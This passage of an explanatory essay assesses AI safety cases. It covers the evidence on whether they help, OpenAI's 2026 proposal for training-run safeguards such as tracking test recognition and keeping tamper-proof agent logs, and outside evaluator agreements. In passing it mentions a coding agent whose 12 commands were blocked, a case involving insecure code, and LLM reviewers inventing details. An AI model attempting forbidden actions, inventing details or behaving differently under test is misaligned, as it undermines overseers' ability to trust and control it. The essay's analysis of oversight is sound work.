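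Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review assurance cases. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote instructions based on those rules, and gave them to four models with several assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They rated each model's reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models could detect and describe some faults, but they also invented some details and wrote comments too general to help the author. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews.

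Newer models would probably do better. But the three ratings measure the quality of a review as a piece of writing for the case's author, not whether the reviewer would reject an unsafe system and accept a safe one. A review could get high ratings for finding vague wording in the coding agent's case even if it never mentioned insecure code.

There is even less evidence about human reviewers. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly view safety cases favourably, and accidents such as the Nimrod's show how review can fail. Neither kind of evidence compares people who reviewed a system using a structured case with people who reviewed the same system without one. There also appears to be no study linking structured cases to fewer accidents or to better decisions about releasing AI systems.

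The effect of safety cases on accidents would be very hard to measure. Suppose one industrial plant in 1,000 has a serious accident each year, and safety cases halve that rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence, researchers would need about 37,000 plant-years with safety cases and the same number without. With 200 plants in each group, the study would take about 185 years. Comparing an industry before and after it adopted safety cases is quicker but less reliable, because other things change too. For example, Britain's offshore safety cases were one of several reforms that followed Piper Alpha.

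The lack of evidence that safety cases improve decisions is only weak evidence against them, because a real benefit could easily have gone unmeasured. Without that evidence, a developer shouldn't treat having a safety case as a reason to think its system is safer.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring "structured safety documentation" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

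Under the proposal, developers should review their training data both with AI agents and by hand, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block the run, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. The outline from thezvi adds worst-case stress tests of alignment, an analysis of earlier runs and a complete account of the remaining risks. Staff would write dissents as pre-mortems, imagining that the run has gone wrong and explaining why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run, and OpenAI would investigate misalignment incidents and later disclose its findings.

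The proposal addresses some of the critics' objections. Written dissents give somebody the job of arguing against the run, which should reduce the bias that Leveson described. Reviewing training data and naming the people who accept the remaining risk are close to what Feakins and colleagues recommend. However, the proposal leaves out deployment, so it keeps the division into stages that they object to.

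OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify these practices. Until it is finished, outsiders can't tell which results would be good enough for a run to continue. The Indian Express reports blocking thresholds for test recognition but gives no values. A pre-mortem could easily become a formality if nobody has to answer it, so the framework will also need a rule for when a dissenter remains unpersuaded and all three approvers want to go ahead.

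The blogger behind thezvi thinks that completing the full list would put developers far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto as well, because the three approvers are all senior managers. He also wants an incident to count from the moment a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. The coding agent's 12 blocked commands would then be incidents that the developer had to explain, whereas under a definition based on harm they would be evidence that the permission check worked.

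By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI says the requirements slow its releases. The report describes the process the company has adopted, but doesn't establish that its safety cases come close to the ideal it described seven weeks earlier.

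OpenAI lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it has held back. It cancelled the release in the same week as the September proposal, before the framework existed, so the new approach can't be credited with the decision. If anything, the cancellation shows that poor test results can stop a release without a full safety case, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on them.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards. A manager in that position has a reason to accept a weak argument for continuing. Shared standards would reduce this pressure, which is one of OpenAI's arguments for them.

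Outside reviewers are the other protection against weak arguments. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess alignment and safeguards, complementing its safety cases. According to thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

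These terms let outsiders publicly challenge part of the argument, which is more scrutiny than most AI safety cases have faced. thezvi thinks they still fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.
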